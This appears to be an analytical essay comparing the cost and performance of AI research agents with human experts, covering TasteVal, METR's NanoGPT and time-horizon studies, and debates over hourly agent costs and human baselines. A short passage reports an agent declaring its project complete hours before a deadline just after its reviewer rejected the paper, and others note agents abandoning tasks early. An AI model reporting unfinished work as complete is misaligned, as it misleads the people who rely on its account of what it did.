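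The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Twenty models made six attempts at each task, except for a few models that refused one of the tasks.

The main result is a compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two runs' final scores and divide the GPU time the expert needed to reach it by the GPU time the model needed. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30 (95% CI 1.15–4.37), so it matched the experts with less than half the experiment compute. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came next at 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, which would mean no advantage over the experts.

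Opus 5.5's lead in final score is much smaller. It scored 1.14 (1.01–1.31) on a scale where a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

The two measures also give very different rates of progress. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7–5.0) since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Their final score relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

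Diminishing returns can explain the difference. Late in a run the score curve is nearly flat, so a slightly better result takes many more hours of computing. If scores grew with the fifth root of compute, a researcher who was twice as efficient would score only 15% higher, and would need to be 32 times as efficient to double the score.

The individual results fit this explanation. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose fourfold (0.07 to 0.28) and the final score rose by a factor of 3.2 (0.22 to 0.70). From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold, but the final score rose by a factor of only 1.6. Older models were on the steep part of the experts' curve, where extra efficiency raises the score a lot, and recent ones are on the flat part. The 3.0-month figure is relevant to a lab that is short of GPUs, and the 14.6-month figure is relevant to someone who wants the best result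 from a fixed 40 hours.

In dollars, the agents' advantage is far larger than 2.3. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time and all supporting agents, and an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly salary. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted score against total spending. On the four tasks shown individually, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the best human at lower cost throughout, so the curves never cross and there is no finite expenditure horizon within the budgets they tested. When they pooled all the tasks, they found no clear sign that the experts would overtake the models with more GPU time.

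### The same model, two verdicts

Both studies tested Opus 4.8, and their results look contradictory. In the NanoGPT study, humans became more cost-effective above $3,300. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8's average final score was level with the best experts' (1.01, with an interval of 0.80–1.37) at a cost of about $290 a run. That would imply an expenditure horizon of at least about $9,000.

Different starting points may explain part of this. TasteVal's tasks were new, whereas record 78 of the speedrun came after nearly two years of work by dozens of people, and a few earlier records already credited AI agents. In the apple-picking model, only the earlier agents' work puts a new agent at a disadvantage, because people pick high and low apples at the same rate. But real contributors seem to have started with the easy improvements. METR estimates that a 1% speedup cost them only about $200 early in the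 contest, when they were mostly importing or adapting known techniques. An agent starting from record 78 may therefore have had fewer improvements within reach than the model implies.

The TasteVal experts may also have had too little time for the kind of work humans do better. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort the final submissions by novelty, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. None of the human submissions, and none of the AI submissions it labelled, counted as invented. In the speedrun, by contrast, METR classified 33% of the records between January 2025 and March 2026 as invented. The two studies define invention differently, but a contest of 40 GPU-hours seems to reward skilled adaptation of known methods. It can't show whether humans would pull ahead over several months.

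### What makes a human baseline fair

TasteVal's main comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over its runs against the best human attempt, which is the least GPU time any expert needed to reach a given score. The experts' results varied widely, so Opus 5.5's lead over an average expert would be larger. Taking the best human attempt is also a form of best-of-k, so the cost of all k attempts should count. With three experts per task on average, that comes to about $27,000 rather than $9,123. Unsuccessful human attempts affect other measures too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises METR's time horizons by 28–47%.

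The comparison also depends on how well the humans know the task. One speedrun contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes on the latest one. METR's $2,500 is therefore the cost of work by someone who already knows the contest. TasteVal's experts knew their field but not the task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, with only a general description of the problem.

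The experts still had to learn how to work with the coding agent. A monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, usually for leaving out necessary details, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Rejections used no GPU time, so they did not directly lower the experts' compute efficiency, but they used paid hours. An expert with more practice would probably have cost less than $9,123.

The rule against AI help suits TasteVal's purpose, because an expert who asked Opus 5.5 for ideas would no longer provide a separate measurement of human taste. However, the experts did have an AI to write their code, so their scores measure what a person can do with an agent as programmer. That differs from both unaided human work and how a researcher would normally work in 2026.

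Under the equal GPU limit, the experts' runs cost 32 times as much as Opus 5.5's. This makes the agent's result more impressive, though nobody knows how much better it would do with another $8,800. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a modest increase in spending with an older model, Opus 5.0, by making it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. Total cost rose by 53% and compute efficiency by 38%, but the interval for the efficiency change runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

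Agents may also leave part of a larger budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents had separate budgets for tokens, computing and time, and could check all three at any time. Both spent less than half of the API budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. TasteVal did not let agents stop early, and METR's software prompted them to continue. Researchers need such rules to measure performance across the full range of budgets, but the rules also provide some of the persistence that a human expert would show without prompting.

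Both studies also gave agents a numerical score to improve, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so it is unknown how much their performance would have fallen without them.

### Humans working with agents

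A lab can also have a person and an agent work together. METR's note includes a hypothetical curve for a human assisted by an agent, which lies above the curves for a human alone and an agent alone. This is the expected result if people use agents only where they help. But METR also cites an earlier study by Becker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that people with AI assistance can do worse than people without it. METR would like to see an experiment comparing humans with and without AI help, but says it would be difficult to organise.

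In the apple-picking model, as in the earlier cost-saving example, the best plan is to pay the agent first and then switch to the human. With the invented numbers above and a budget of $10,000, about $1,800 goes to the agent and $8,200 to the human. Together they find 71% of the improvements, compared with 63% for the human alone and 40% for the agent alone. This calculation leaves out any help the two might give each other, such as an expert steering the agent away from a dead end.

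TasteVal's prices suggest that adding a full Opus 5.5 run to an expert's attempt would raise the cost by about 3%, from $9,123 to $9,405. Even a small improvement would justify that increase, provided that the expert didn't spend many extra hours checking the agent's work. At the study's salary rate of $119 an hour, two and a half hours of checking would cost more than the agent run.

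## Time-horizon records: what agents cost and how human times are set

METR's widely shared time-horizon chart also compares agents with people, but not on equal budgets. It ranks agents by how long the tasks they can do take people, and METR tries to give each agent as many tokens as it can make use of. The chart's underlying records cover far more tasks than the NanoGPT and TasteVal studies, and researchers have used them to debate whether agents are becoming cheaper or more expensive relative to people.

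### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Agents attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The goal in the RE-Bench tasks is to score as high as possible, so METR set their length at eight hours and counted an attempt as a pass if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

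For each agent, METR then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, since p is 1/2 when t equals h. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

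The fit uses every task, so results on tasks much shorter or longer than h also affect h. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This lowered the 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, even though it raised the model's success rate, because the fitted curve became steeper.

METR aims to measure the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to level off, which for most models happened far below the limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes six runs per task up to a token and time limit, followed by a check that the model had enough tokens. The page does not state the limit. A limit that is ample for one generation of models may be too low for the next,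 as AISI found with its cyber tasks.

METR has also changed the tasks as models improved. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which METR attributes largely to a slightly different mix of tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The dispute over cost is based on the earlier records.

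### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much an agent costs per hour of human work. Ord defined this as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money allowed per task, rather than METR's total spending, because METR runs some models far past the point where they stop improving.

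Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a diagonal line. Ord calls the point where a model's curve touches the cheapest such line its "sweet spot". Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon up to that point, and returns diminish beyond it. At the "saturation point", 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold that Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary.

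At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost much more near their plateaus. Multiplying Ord's hourly costs by the time horizons gives the budget each task would need.

| | Horizon | Cost per hour | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, small budget | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
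| GPT-5, large budget | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 at its full horizon | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

GPT-5's budget rises about 24-fold while its horizon less than triples. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending and that practical use will fall further and further behind the trend. But Ord cautioned that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the price of o1, an expensive model, so the true costs might be several times lower.

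Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents may cost more to run. They may be doing larger tasks, or they may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a person charges $120 an hour. One agent does a 1-hour task for $6, and its successor does a 4-hour task for $24. The cost has quadrupled, but both agents cost 5% of the human price, so this kind of progress can continue without making agents uncompetitive. If the successor instead needs $240 for the 4-hour task, it costs 50% of the human price and would lose its cost advantage if that share doubled.

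Ord's hourly cost already accounts for task length, so the two sides agree on what to measure. They disagree about what the data show, and the curves in Redwood Research's post can't resolve this because they were invented for illustration. The post's author suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

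### The price of a successful run

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public records took each model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as that model's 50% horizon, and divided the token cost by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio is about 3% for recent frontier models, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, 3% would be $3.60 an hour.

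The results differ so much mainly because Ord divides the budget cap by the horizon. A model's horizon depends on its results across the whole suite, including tasks much longer than the horizon, and the cap has to be high enough to cover those tasks too. Suppose an agent always spends $2 for each hour a task would take a human, and its fitted horizon reaches 2 hours only once it can finish some of the 8-hour tasks. Those tasks need a cap of $16, so Ord's method gives $16/2 = $8 per hour, four times the agent's actual rate.

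GPT-5's records follow the same pattern. Its successful runs on tasks of 1 to 2 hours cost a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the cap exceeded $10. As the cap rose above $10, the horizon grew mostly because GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

Prices also explain some of the gap. A version of Ord's method, applied to the newer data with list prices for most models, gives $5 to $59 an hour. Even by this method, every model costs less than half as much as Ord's human engineer. The median successful run near each model's horizon is cheaper still, by a factor of 9 to 64. An error that varies this much between models could easily create or hide a trend. Ord's figure is still useful for showing how much an evaluator must be willing to spend on a single task to reproduce METR's horizon, but it isn't what a typical task costs.

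The 3% figure has the opposite bias, because it covers only successes. Among tasks that take people equally long, an agent tends to solve the ones that are easy for it, and those use few tokens. Users also pay for failed attempts. If half the attempts fail, the total cost per success is 6% of the human price when failures cost the same as successes, and 18% when they cost five times as much.

With failures included, the median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they failed, but barely changed for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed, the ratios were also well below 1. Neither check showed an upward trend. The checks support the flat trend better than the exact figure of 3%, because a median may not reflect a few very expensive failures that a user would still have to pay for.

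The test with spending caps addresses the selection problem more directly. It multiplies the probability that an agent passes a task by the probability that a passing run costs less than the cap, and takes the longest task for which the product is at least 50%. Since 2024, this affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of the human cost. A cap also limits spending on failures. If each attempt costs at most 1/32 of the human cost and half of them succeed, total spending per success is at most 1/16 of the human cost, or about 6%. Tight caps leave fewer models on the trend line, but growth at the frontier evidently did not depend on spending close to what a person would charge.

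METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed on every attempt at another third. Users therefore can't always get a success by paying for more attempts, even when each attempt costs little.

Someone also has to check the agent's work. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on small issues from METR's own code, its maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a submission. Even if reviewing two hours' worth of work took no longer, the review would take about 3% of the time a human would need to do the work, which is about the same as the ratio of the agent's cost to the human's.

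The costs in the reanalysis are approximate. For most runs, METR's data contain only a total token count, so the reanalysis priced every token at the average of the input and output prices, which assumes that agents read and write equal amounts. Agents usually read far more than they write, and input is cheaper, so this probably overstates the cost. Still, the estimates roughly matched the exact costs METR had recorded for a few runs.

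AISI's work on token use gives some support to the flat trend. For 211 of METR's tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed with the time a person takes. Tokens rose as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At a power of 1.0, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about five times as many. Tokens per human hour therefore stay level or fall as tasks get longer. However, using the success with the fewest tokens is even more selective than using the median success, and the comparison mixes tokens from different models.

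### Human attempts that failed

The human cost in the ratio also leaves out failed attempts. On tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and only those 286 could be used to set a task's length. A company that hired the same contractors would also have had to pay for the other 272.

Kwa and colleagues counted the contractors' failures, fitted the same kind of curve to their results, and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The researchers had expected about eight hours, since METR paid for up to eight hours per task. The same paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so on this reading a model already had a longer horizon than METR's contractors in 2025.

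Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low and give two reasons for using only successful attempts. The first is practical, since METR would need many more attempts to measure how the chance of success on each task grows with time. The second is that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruption. The pay scheme encouraged quick guesses and giving up, because contractors could earn more by moving on to another task.

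These are good reasons not to treat 1.5 hours as the limit of human ability, but they don't fully justify dropping failed human runs while counting failed agent runs. Agents also give up early, and METR counts those runs as failures. Kwa and colleagues attributed 16 of a sample of 32 failed o1 runs to abandoning the task prematurely. They acknowledge that dropping human failures makes tasks look shorter and so understates what agents can do, particularly on long tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeed. ErnestScribbler's correction for these failures raised horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

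### Contractors and people in the job

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this on the issues from METR's own code. In the four cases where they timed both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

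The agents succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour horizon therefore better describes two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer than by someone who knows the code. The difference also affects the cost ratio. If an agent costs 3% as much as a contractor, and a maintainer on the same hourly pay is 5 to 18 times as fast, the agent costs 15–54% as much as the maintainer. Four issues from one repository can't establish that range, and the gap should be smaller on METR's main tasks, which need little background knowledge. But the gap could matter more to an employer than anything in the dispute between Ord and the reanalysis.

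The choice of whose completion times to use can change how fast time horizons appear to grow, as well as how long they are. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. With those estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. This seems to be partly because the annotators underestimated the times for easy issues. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four issues rated at under 15 minutes, but their times on two issues rated at one to four hours agreed with the estimates. Underestimating times only for easy tasks lowers the horizons of weak models most, which makes progress look faster.

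METR's main data may have a similar distortion. If METR assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, that could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had. Difficulty for agents also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible cause is that, in METR's recordings of tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

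### Estimated times for long tasks

METR timed successful human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimated human times for the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as one reason not to take METR's time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

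In its note on modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times within a factor of four. These errors don't average out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately the ones whose times are too high, so strong models get too much credit for solving them. METR's rough correction would shorten the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anything from zero to 60%. Counting failed human attempts would lengthen them by a similar amount.

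METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling decisions. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because it removed the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the current suite.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers should explain any difference between the statistics used for the human and model results. If there is no human baseline, they should say why and justify the reference point they use instead. METR's time horizons would need both kinds of explanation, because METR measures people by how long their successful attempts take and agents by their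 success rate across all runs, and most of its longest tasks have no human baseline.
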